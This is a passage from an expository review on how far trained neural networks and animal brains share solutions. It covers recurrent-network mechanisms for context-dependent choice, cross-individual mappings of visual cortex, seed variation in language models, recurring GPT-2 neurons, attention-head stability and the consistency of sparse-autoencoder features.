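where ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. Selection vector modulation is then w · (Δs ⊙ ḡ), and the other two mechanisms are similar products of w with a known list. With 100 input weights to choose, the researchers could make one mechanism large and the other two zero, while ensuring that irrelevant pulses had no lasting effect. Blending such solutions produced any mixture they wanted. The recurrent connections stayed as training had left them, so two networks with identical recurrent connections can select evidence by different mechanisms.

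The engineered networks made choices much like the rats'. Their trial-averaged activity also resembled the recordings, whichever mechanism they used. The similarity between rats and monkeys in trial-averaged activity is therefore weak evidence that the two species share a mechanism. In 30 engineered networks with different amounts of direct input modulation, the neural and behavioural slopes were closely linked, as predicted.

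Agreement between seeds can therefore be misleading evidence of universality. The engineered networks show that the task does not require selection vector modulation, though a researcher who looked only at the 1,000 trained networks might conclude that it does. The agreement among the trained networks came largely from the training method and the architecture. The rats' varied slopes suggest that real brains use a wider range of solutions.

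Changing a network's architecture can change which mechanism it uses. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, trained networks whose recurrent connections had rank one. In such a network, all recurrent signals pass through a single weighted sum of the units' activity. That sum fixes the direction of the selection vector, so context can't change that direction. These networks still solved the task, but only by input modulation. Zhang and colleagues then built a rank-three network that used only selection vector modulation. From it they derived single-neuron and population signatures that might help experimenters distinguish the mechanisms in animals.

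### Shared fixed points and varied geometry

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known early survey of trained recurrent networks. It covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. Each combination was trained from 30 seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

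One comparison of the networks used a version of canonical correlation analysis, which measures the geometry of activity. The other used each network's fixed points, the states in which its activity changes little or not at all. In one task, a network had to remember the latest value, plus or minus one, on each of three inputs. A typical network stored the eight possible combinations as eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the activity to the correct corner when an input changed.

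Geometry differed systematically between architectures and activation functions, but the arrangement of fixed points and the routes between them were much more alike. This comparison calls for some caution because the method could compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points. In the memory task, the researchers discarded networks that didn't have the most common number, which made up fewer than 10% of the total.

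Their third task was a simpler version of the rats' task, in which the network added up one of two noisy inputs depending on context. All the architectures formed approximate line attractors, although some spread the running total over more dimensions than others. A trained network could also resemble an untrained network more closely than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function. A high correlation in geometry can therefore reflect the choice of activation function more than what the networks have learned.

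The recurring fixed points are compatible with the individual differences that Pagan and colleagues found. Their engineered networks kept the line attractors of the trained networks they came from and differed only in how pulses reached those attractors, so two networks can have the same fixed points and still select evidence differently.

### When training finds one solution or many

Even a line attractor isn't necessary to solve the context task. However, when Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 networks on the task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, all of them found essentially the same solution, with one line attractor per context. A linear mapping could predict one network's activity from another's with high accuracy.

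The researchers then trained further networks with a penalty for resembling the first, based on how well the new network's activity could predict the old one's. If they had penalised prediction in the opposite direction, the new network could have reduced the penalty by keeping a copy of the old solution and adding a lot of unrelated activity. The new networks solved the task with oscillations instead of line attractors, and encoded the context in the shape of the activity's path rather than in the region it occupied. Across the tasks studied, such alternative solutions sometimes did better than the standard ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

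Varying the seed therefore samples only the solutions that training readily finds. *KPFlow* (2025) describes the same bias in recurrent networks, which tend to form simple attractors and reuse them when trained on several tasks.

Other tasks do produce several solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) traced a two-neuron network's solution to its starting connections. Testing larger networks outside their training conditions revealed further differences, much as heat revealed hidden differences between crabs. Solutions can also vary because the target is loosely specified. In the rhythm-switching task, networks had to produce rhythms within broad frequency bands, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* notes that they could do so with peaks at different frequencies.

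Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined what makes solutions more or less varied. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering inputs, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves and path integration. They compared networks with different starting weights on three measures: dynamics (how differently activity evolved over time), weights (the distance between connection matrices after the best one-to-one matching of units) and behaviour (how much performance varied between networks when trials or delays were twice as long as in training).

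| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| More units | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Low-rank or sparse connections encouraged | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Fewer kinds of dynamics worked for the harder tasks, which had more input and output channels, longer delays or an extra output. Cao and Yamins had predicted this with what they call the contravariance principle. But the networks' weights differed more on harder tasks, so networks can become more universal in their dynamics while becoming less so in their weights.

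Feature learning means that training reshapes a network's internal activity, rather than leaving the network to rely on the random features it started with. Stronger feature learning made networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but made their behaviour on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks overfitted. Huang and colleagues held feature learning constant when they compared network sizes. Without this control, larger networks tend to rely more on their random starting features, which can make their dynamics less alike.

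These results show whether each factor makes networks more or less alike, but not whether two networks in a given condition count as the same, because the scale of the dynamical measure depends on its settings. Huang and colleagues also did not examine how these factors affect which of several qualitatively different solutions a network learns, the kind of variation Pagan and colleagues described. Requiring networks to report the size of a difference as well as its sign made their dynamics more alike, so Huang and colleagues suggest that training animals on an additional subtask might reduce individual differences in behaviour.

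### Why brains might settle elsewhere

Gradient training tends to favour small weights, but a brain also has to pay for its activity and cope with noise. In their later study of memory, Qian and Pehlevan showed that these demands conflict. They considered a linear network that must reproduce a stimulus after a delay T. Let x(t) be its activity at time t for a stimulus of size 1, and let q(t) be how strongly a small push to each unit at that time would affect the final output. Since the output must equal 1,

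q(t) · x(t) = 1

throughout the delay. The two vectors can't both be short, and adding up over the delay gives

E_x E_q ≥ T²,

where E_x is the total squared activity and E_q the total squared sensitivity to noise. A network at this limit that halves its activity cost must double its sensitivity. Standard training from small weights leads instead to the persistent activity that goes with economical connections.

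To see which balance between small weights and low activity best matches a real brain, Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce a single choice signal recorded from the premotor cortex of mice in a memory task. They used training data that ended just after the cue to respond, then compared the networks' later output with the mice's. The signal rose and failed to decay when training mostly favored small weights, and it decayed too quickly when training mostly favored low activity. Networks with an intermediate balance predicted the recordings better, and only those trained with noise kept a stable memory when the cue came late. Standard training favors small weights, so it may miss solutions that brains use even on a simple task.

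## Matching one individual's visual cortex to another's

Researchers can directly compare the visual responses of many animals, people and networks by showing them all the same photographs. Brains and networks share edge detectors, but beyond these, it is less clear how flexible a mapping must be to turn one individual's visual responses into another's.

### The strictest mapping that works

Thobani and colleagues define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible.

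The definition requires the set of mappings to be accurate and strict. To be accurate, it must contain mappings that predict one individual's responses from another's as well as any function could. Those predictions may still be imperfect, because one animal may respond identically to two images that another animal distinguishes. To be strict, the set should contain only what it needs for this accuracy. One-to-one matching is stricter than linear mapping because pairings of cells are a small subset of linear mappings.

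Nobody can search through all possible sets of functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a handful of standard methods. They also checked whether each method could tell brain areas apart. A good method should find that one mouse's primary visual cortex resembles the same area in other mice more than it resembles their other visual areas. The researchers scored this as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

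where a is an area's average dissimilarity to the same area in other individuals, and b is its average dissimilarity to all other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75. An overly strict method might find poor matches everywhere, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, and score only 0.22. An overly flexible one might find good matches everywhere, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, and score 0.67.

### Why the activation function hides similarity

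The first population consisted of image-recognition networks that differed only in their random seed. Thobani and colleagues fitted mappings on 8,000 photographs and tested them on another 2,000. Soft matching, the version of one-to-one matching that allows unequal numbers of cells, did worst. Linear regression did better, but was only moderately accurate in the middle layers.

A linear mapping between the networks worked well at every layer when the researchers compared the weighted sums that go into the units' activation functions, even though the change of seed had seemed to produce quite different representations. The networks' outputs diverged at each activation function, but the weighted sums in the next layer agreed again.

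A small example shows how the divergence arises. Network A has two units with input totals z₁ and z₂, which vary independently across images and are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Network B has a unit whose input total is (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

1. Before the activation function, a linear mapping from A predicts B's unit perfectly, because B's total is a weighted sum of A's totals.
2. The activation function replaces negative totals with zero. If z₁ is 3 and z₂ is −1, A's units output 3 and 0, and B's unit outputs 1.41.
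3. If z₂ falls to −3, A's units still output 3 and 0, but B's unit now outputs 0. The outputs of A no longer contain the information that determines B's response.
4. Over all images, the best linear mapping from A's outputs explains 82% of the variance in B's output. If B's unit instead mixes many of A's units equally, the figure falls towards 54%.

Thobani and colleagues' networks used a smooth activation function, log(1 + eᶻ), which never reaches zero. The function is nonlinear but loses no information, so the researchers could invert it. Their new mapping inverts it for one network, applies a linear mapping to the resulting summed inputs, then applies the activation function again to predict the other network's outputs.

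This mapping was substantially more accurate than linear regression. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns was far more flexible but hardly more accurate, and it was worse at distinguishing layers. Networks with different seeds were therefore much more alike than either soft matching or linear regression had indicated.

The example explains why the outputs diverge, but not why the totals agree again in the next layer. For that to happen, the next layer's weights must combine the outputs in a way that brings out what the two networks have in common.

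### Mice, people and monkeys

Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison with recordings from mice and brain scans of people. They didn't know the neurons' activation function, so they used an approximation. The methods ranked as follows for accuracy:

| Population | Stimuli | Soft matching | Linear regression | Mapping that allows for the activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with different seeds | 10,000 photographs | Worst | Better | Best |
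| 31 mice, six brain areas | 118 visual stimuli | Worst | Better | Best |
| People, seven visual areas | 1,000 photographs | Worst | Best | About as good as linear regression |

The low rank of soft matching should be interpreted differently for mice, humans and networks. Electrodes record only a small sample of a mouse's neurons, so a cell's true counterpart in another mouse will usually be missing from the data. One-to-one matching would therefore do badly even if the two brains were identical, whereas a weighted sum can often approximate a missing cell's responses. The human scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel averages over many neurons, so the human result is weak evidence about single cells. This averaging may also explain why allowing for the activation function gave no clear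 gain in people. The network result is the easiest to interpret, because the researchers could read out every unit they wanted to compare.

Kar and DiCarlo (2025) made some allowance for the missing cells when they compared monkeys in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*. They showed eight macaques the same 640 images for a tenth of a second each and recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that is critical for recognising objects. To interpret the results, they also made artificial datasets in which one "monkey" was an exact copy of another, a linear transformation of it, a nonlinear transformation or a mixture.

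Matching neurons one to one showed a partial correspondence between monkeys, too weak for their codes to be identical but strong enough to suggest that some neurons have nearly identical counterparts in other monkeys. Linear mapping from many neurons to one explained only about 60% of the variance, even after Kar and DiCarlo extrapolated to correct for limited sampling. They concluded that linear transformations alone cannot account for the differences between monkeys.

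The missing 40% may make the monkeys look more different than they are. In the example above, a linear mapping between outputs explained only 54 to 82% of the variance, although the input totals matched perfectly. Similarly, the inputs to two monkeys' neurons could be closely related even if the linear match between their spikes is far from perfect. Those inputs are hard to measure directly, so Thobani and colleagues' mapping would be a more practical test.

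Kar and DiCarlo's 60% is also a standard for artificial networks in the same test, but a fair comparison should run in both directions. Two real brains can each predict the other, so Thobani and colleagues require the same of a network and a brain. In one test, they compared ordinary networks with networks that arrange their units on a simulated sheet of cortex. Linear mappings from network to brain barely distinguished the two kinds, whereas mappings from brain to network distinguished them strongly and favoured networks with a moderate spatial constraint. The reverse test might also have shown a mismatch between mouse brains and the path-integration networks that predicted mouse recordings well despite having few grid cells.

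### Preferred axes

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that the tuning of single cells is not arbitrary, even if linear mappings work better than one-to-one matching. A brain could mix its cells' tuning curves without losing information, as the rotated animal did in the table of four invented animals. But each cell defines one axis of the space of possible responses, and the study found that these axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

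This is compatible with the poor performance of soft matching. Single cells can match better across individuals than random mixtures of cells would and still predict each other less accurately than a fitted weighted sum does. Thobani and colleagues suggest that the true transform class is stricter than linear mapping but looser than pairing. It might allow mixing only within small groups of cells.

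Khosla and colleagues found that with the preferred axes, fewer neurons need to be active, later stages need less wiring, and the code generalises better under biologically realistic constraints. In the cortex, some of these axes correspond to faces, places and food. Networks given no information about how much these categories matter to people also develop units selective for particular categories, so that importance may not be needed to explain why the cortex has cells for them.

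The activation function offers a more general explanation. It acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units before applying it changes the output. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 networks to classify small images while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. This fits the explanation, but soft matching, the measure of alignment they used, also reflects what the population as a whole represents. Pushing a network away from the reference may therefore have removed useful information as well as changing its axes.

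Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under some conditions, networks that match linearly must also match unit by unit. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero creates a bend, or change in slope, in the next layer's totals where its own total crosses zero. No invertible linear mapping can remove this bend. If two networks match linearly in both this layer and the next, their bends must therefore fall in the same places, which requires each unit to be a rescaled copy of a unit in the other network. In the example above, A's units bend at z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, while B's unit bends at z₁ + z₂ = 0, so if the next layer used these units, its totals in A and B could not match exactly.

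The proof covers only units that the network uses, meaning that their totals cross zero for some images and the next layer gives them some weight. Let d be the number of units in the layer, and m the smallest number of used units with which any network of the same general design can solve the task. The theorem guarantees that the share of matching units is at least

m / d.

If a task requires 80 units, at least 80% of the units in a layer of 100 must match, but in a layer of 1,000 only 8% are guaranteed to. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the choice between strict and loose comparisons matters little for hard tasks.

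Real cases can be far from that ideal. In Thobani and colleagues' networks, the totals were close to linearly related at every layer, yet matching single units still did worst. The networks may have had many more units than the task required, or the linear match may not have been close enough. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions of their result for approximate matches, but m would be very hard to calculate for a task such as recognising photographs.

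### From seed differences to shared dimensions

The first research on seeds in vision networks had found less similarity between networks. Mehrer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained networks that differed only in their starting weights and compared them with representational similarity analysis. The networks were about equally accurate, but their similarity structures differed substantially in the middle and later layers. The relationships between categories were largely consistent across networks, while those between individual images within a category varied more. Mehrer and colleagues advised neuroscientists to base their conclusions on groups of networks instead of a single one.

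Later methods have changed how to interpret this finding. Two networks can differ in similarity structure and still be related by a linear mapping, as the reference and distorted animals were. Thobani and colleagues' comparison of input totals suggests that much of the difference between seeds either can be accounted for by a linear mapping or comes from the activation function. Other researchers now score each dimension of a network's activity separately instead of giving the whole network a single score.

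*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) uses principal components as its dimensions. The researchers took 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights and tried to predict each of their 36,596 components from the activity of every other network. A component's universality score was the median correlation. Most components scored near 0, while a small group scored near 1. The pattern was similar in 19 networks with different architectures, and in nine networks that shared an architecture but had learned different tasks, such as naming objects, detecting rotated images or solving jigsaw puzzles.

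The count exaggerates how different the networks are because it weights all components equally, regardless of how much variance they have. The universal components tended to be among the largest, so two networks can share most of their activity even if they share few components.

The universal components were also the easiest to predict from fMRI scans of eight people. Across the three sets of trained networks, the rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.61 to 0.68. Part of this correlation arose because large components tend to score highly on both measures, and it fell to 0.29 to 0.40 after Chen and Bonner controlled for the components' rank by size. Reducing each network to its five or ten most universal components did not noticeably lower its representational similarity to the brain.

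Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, applied a stricter test to 162 vision models. For each model, they built a table S of the similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects, then approximated it as

S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that gives some photographs high weights and others low ones, for example high weights for animals. The researchers then paired the columns of every two models one to one. A dimension's universality score was its average match with its partners, corrected for chance.

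The highest score was 0.54. Fitting the same model again from a different random start gave a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recurred imperfectly. Average scores for several controls put the trained models' agreement in context:

| Dimensions scored | Compared with | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |
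| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Raw image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |

The untrained networks agreed with one another at least as well as the trained models did. As with the random odour code, agreement alone is therefore not evidence of shared learning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained models, because they differed in task and training data as well as architecture. But training did change what the networks agreed on, since untrained networks shared almost nothing with trained ones.

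Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques support this distinction. Trained networks with higher universality predicted the monkeys' neural responses better (r = 0.74), but there was almost no correlation among untrained networks (r = 0.06). The link with human behaviour is less clear. In a task where people chose the odd one out of three images, universality predicted how well a network matched their choices even among untrained networks (r = 0.67), so architecture and image statistics may explain part of the link.

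Mahner and colleagues also asked volunteers to judge what the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension had in common. The volunteers found no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or concept, and sometimes also looked similar. Researchers who study only the features they can name may therefore overestimate how universal a network's features are. The features they leave out also matter, because removing a model-specific dimension damaged a model's similarity table about as much as removing a universal one.

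The researchers found no reliable effect of architecture, model size or accuracy on universality, although some of these comparisons involved few models. Narrow training seemed to reduce universality. Among networks with the same architecture and dataset, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on simpler visual tasks such as removing noise. In another comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

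### A common geometry without shared images

All the mappings so far rely on responses to the same images. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, tried to align eight people's fMRI responses without any shared images. Each person had seen up to 10,000 photographs up to three times each, and most of the photographs were different for each person. The method had four steps:

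1. For each person separately, the researchers trained an encoder to turn a brain response into a shorter list of numbers. Training rewarded the encoder for giving similar lists to repeat viewings of one photograph and different lists to different photographs.
2. For each pair of people, they grouped the lists into clusters and matched the clusters by their similarities to one another, without using the photographs.
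3. They found the rotation that best brought the matched points together, then repeatedly updated the matches and the rotation.
4. They combined the rotations for all pairs into one rotation per person, which placed everyone in a common space.

The researchers tested the alignment on 515 photographs that everyone had seen and that had not been used to fit it. For each response in one person's data, they found the nearest response in another person's data. The two responses were to the same photograph 82% of the time, compared with about 0.2% by chance. When the researchers instead fitted a rotation for each pair of people, using other photographs that both had seen, the match rate was 88%. A general linear mapping gave 89%. The distances between responses are therefore similar enough across people to recover most of the correspondence from those distances alone.

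The small difference between a rotation and a general linear mapping may partly result from how the data were encoded, so it is not clear evidence of a very strict transform class for human vision. Every person's data passed through an encoder with the same design and training objective, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues note that they have not separated its contribution from the brain's. The encoder includes a form of canonical correlation analysis, which can even out the variance of different dimensions and so remove some of the stretching that would otherwise make a rotation fail. Identifying a photograph is also easier than preserving every distance. After pairwise alignment, the correlation between two people's tables of dissimilarities averaged 0.63.

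The final layers of artificial networks fitted less well. With the best network for each kind of mapping, a near-rotation identified 29% of the photographs and a flexible linear mapping identified 51%. These networks hold much of the same information as the brain but appear to arrange it differently. The comparison favours the brains, though, because the networks' activity did not pass through the encoder.

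People share many more dimensions than the strongest few. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports shared dimensions across nearly four orders of magnitude, after aligning people's responses to natural scenes. If, as Chen and Bonner found, five components are enough to reproduce a network's similarity to the brain, the usual measure of that similarity may miss most of what human brains have in common.

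### What differences between people track

People's visual responses also differ in ways that are stable over time. *High-dimensional structure underlying individual differences in naturalistic visual experience* (Han and Bonner, 2025) analysed fMRI scans of 43 people who watched four films. For each pair of people, it identified the dimensions of activity the two shared and measured how strongly their responses agreed along each. Pairs that responded alike to one set of films also tended to respond alike to the others. This held for more than 100 dimensions, in regions ranging from early visual cortex to areas that process meaning.

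After the films, the participants described what they had seen, and the researchers used a language model to measure how similar the descriptions were. Pairs with more similar brain responses gave more similar descriptions. The researchers then removed the coarse similarities that a simple voxel-by-voxel comparison would detect. The weaker dimensions, ranked 11 to 100, still predicted similarity of recall in the higher areas but no longer did so in early visual cortex.

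Han and Bonner cite earlier studies in which people with similar personality traits, a shared context or a shared perspective responded more alike to stories. These links suggest that part of the variation reflects what a person brings to a film, including past experience, not only chance differences in wiring. Eye movements could also contribute, because the visual cortex receives different input when people look at different parts of a scene. Stable viewing habits could therefore produce stable differences in response even if two viewers' brains used the same code. To separate these causes, researchers would need to track or control where people look.

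## Language models trained from different random seeds

Language models are easier to compare than people because two models given the same text receive exactly the same input, while people watching the same film may look at different parts of it. Comparison is especially easy between copies of a model that differ only in seed, which are the artificial counterpart of cloned animals.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The models below are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then processes each token separately.

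### Agreement in predictions

Models that differ only in seed can make quite different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five copies each of Pythia models, a family of open research models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the difference between two copies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

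KL = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)],

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two copies give to token s. It is zero when the predictions are identical. Averaged over 4,662 positions in a collection of English text, it went through four phases during training:

1. Until about step 16, the copies gave every token nearly the same probability, and the difference between them hardly changed.
2. From step 16 to 256, the copies became much more alike as they learned how common each token is, still without using context.
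3. From step 256 to about 2,000, they diverged sharply as they began to use context.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again. This phase began at about the time that induction heads form. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it.

Every model's prediction error fell throughout, even while the copies were diverging. For example, two copies might at first both give the correct token a probability of 0.1 and agree on all the other tokens. Later, both might give the correct token 0.5, but one copy gives 0.4 to wrong token X and 0.1 to wrong token Y, while the other does the reverse. Both predictions have improved, but the divergence has risen from 0 to 0.6 bits.

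The larger models became alike again faster, while the smallest never did and ended training about as different as they began. Copies agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up less alike than before training. This is a smaller loss than it sounds, because untrained models agree only in treating all tokens almost equally.

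An explanation of how one copy predicts a rare name may therefore fail in another copy simply because that copy doesn't make the same prediction. The trend with size suggests that this problem shrinks in larger models, but the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards.

### Neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2

In an early study of single neurons, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 small models trained from different random seeds, and did the same for GPT-2 medium. They ran 100 million tokens through every model and correlated each neuron's activation with that of every neuron in the other four models of the same size. They counted a neuron as universal if its highest correlation in each of those four models, averaged over the four and corrected for chance as described earlier, was above 0.5.

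In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed this test. The share was about the same in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may be rarer in larger models. But size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 small and the Pythia model are similar in size.

Neurons with a good match in one copy usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only about 0.1 on average. Matching neurons also tended to lie at similar depths in the network. Most universal neurons had a clear meaning, and many belonged to one of a few families:

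- **Token neurons** respond to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.
- **Previous-token neurons** respond to what came just before, such as a comma.
- **Position neurons** respond according to how far into the text the model is.
- **Grammar neurons** respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms.
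- **Topic neurons** respond to subjects such as medicine, or to places in Canada or Japan.

Some neurons in the later layers make a related set of tokens more likely, such as years between 1700 and 2050, while others make such a set less likely. Neurons that promote tokens became steadily more common from about halfway through the network, until neurons that suppress tokens outnumbered them near the end. All five copies of GPT-2 medium had this pattern, and Pythia models of several sizes had largely the same one. The mix of neuron types at each depth was therefore similar across models even though few individual neurons recurred, much as pinwheel density is similar across animals whose orientation maps differ.

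One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. It acts through the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. The neuron makes the residual stream larger, so normalisation shrinks the differences between token scores and the model becomes less confident. Forcing the neuron to be more active did make the predictions more uncertain. GPT-2 small had a similar neuron.

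An interpretation of an arbitrary GPT-2 neuron will therefore rarely apply to a copy trained from a different seed. It is more likely to apply if the neuron is usually silent and occasionally fires strongly, because universal neurons typically behaved this way. If a neuron has no counterpart in the second copy, that copy may still hold the same information, spread over many neurons.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

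For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the tokens before it. The weights for a whole prompt form a table whose rows and columns are tokens. The tokens are the same in every model, so researchers can compare these tables across seeds without aligning anything first.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 model designs. They trained 50 copies of each design with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each 12-layer design, which was the size of GPT-2 small. They defined the stability of head i in one copy as

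Sᵢ = average over other copies of [maxⱼ cos(Aᵢ, Bⱼ)],

where Aᵢ is the head's attention table, Bⱼ is the table of head j in the same layer of another copy, and cos is their cosine similarity averaged over the prompts. A score of 1 means that every other copy has a head with the same attention pattern.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing a head to match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so most heads without a good match in their own layer did not have one in another layer either.

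A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing how alike two unrelated heads would be. All the weights are positive or zero, so the cosine can't be negative. Suppose one head always attends to the first token and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n].

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but a falling baseline would have a similar effect. The baseline similarity between the two heads, which do very different things, is 0.68 for five tokens, 0.54 for ten and 0.30 for fifty.

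The baseline also suggests that redundancy may partly explain the high scores in early and late layers. Heads in those layers were more like the others in their own layer, while heads in the middle layers were the most distinct. If all the heads in a layer behave alike, each will have a close match in another copy, whatever its particular role.

The learning rule also affected stability. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam, a standard rule, and with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In the deeper models, AdamW made heads substantially more stable but barely changed prediction accuracy. Two laboratories could therefore reach different conclusions about universality because they used different learning rules.

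When the researchers removed heads one at a time, the less stable heads in later layers tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy. A circuit description that names particular heads in the middle layers may therefore apply to only one copy of the model, even if those heads are important in that copy.

The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads that write to it, but some of this difference may come from the tests used. The researchers matched heads one to one, whereas they compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment, a looser test that measures similarity structure and ignores rotations.

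### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

To find features that are spread over many neurons, interpretability researchers most often use a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into a large dictionary of features, few of them active at once. It applies the same idea to a network's activity that Olshausen and Field applied to photographs. If h is the list of numbers that the model holds at one token, the autoencoder computes

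z = f(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The function f sets negative values to zero and, in the popular TopK version, keeps only the k largest. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the few active directions. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Versions without a fixed k also add a penalty for active features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

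The autoencoder also starts from random weights, set by its own seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several autoencoders on the activity of the same model, using the same data but different seeds. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as matched if the cosine similarity of the two directions was above 0.7. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 30% of features matched in large autoencoders.

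Small dictionaries are much more consistent. Venhoff and colleagues applied the same test to an autoencoder with just 15 features, which they used to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the features matched.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured the effect of dictionary size on a single model. They used a Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and trained autoencoders of three sizes with two seeds each:

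| Features in dictionary | Active per text (k) | Matched across seeds | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Chance can't explain these matches. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08 with a given feature. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so matched features need not be identical.

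These seeds change only the autoencoder, and the language model stays the same. The mismatches are therefore like differences between repeat measurements of one animal, and are not evidence that separately trained models have different features. If the dictionaries of two separately trained models share half their features, the mismatch might be no larger than that between two autoencoders trained on the same model.

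### Why two dictionaries of one model disagree

Peng and colleagues explain the falling share with a theory in which the model's activity is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features. Some atoms are common in the training text and others are rare. They prove that, under certain conditions, a good dictionary of size m must include atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. Every dictionary should therefore find the commonest atoms, while the rest may depend on the seed. If the frequency of the atom ranked i falls as 1/i², the guaranteed number grows only with the square root of m. A dictionary eight times as large then has about 2.8 times as many guaranteed features, so their share falls even as their number rises.

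The theory also predicts that features in small dictionaries persist in larger ones. In the dictionary of 4,096 features, 72.6% had a match in all five larger dictionaries, as did 72.7% for the second seed. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components fitted to those collections.

Dictionary size explains only part of the drop in the table, because k also doubled at the last step. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, varied k alone on one layer of GPT-2. Raising it from 32 to 64 cut the share of stable features from 62% to 52%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a steeper effect at higher values, with about 64% of features stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256.

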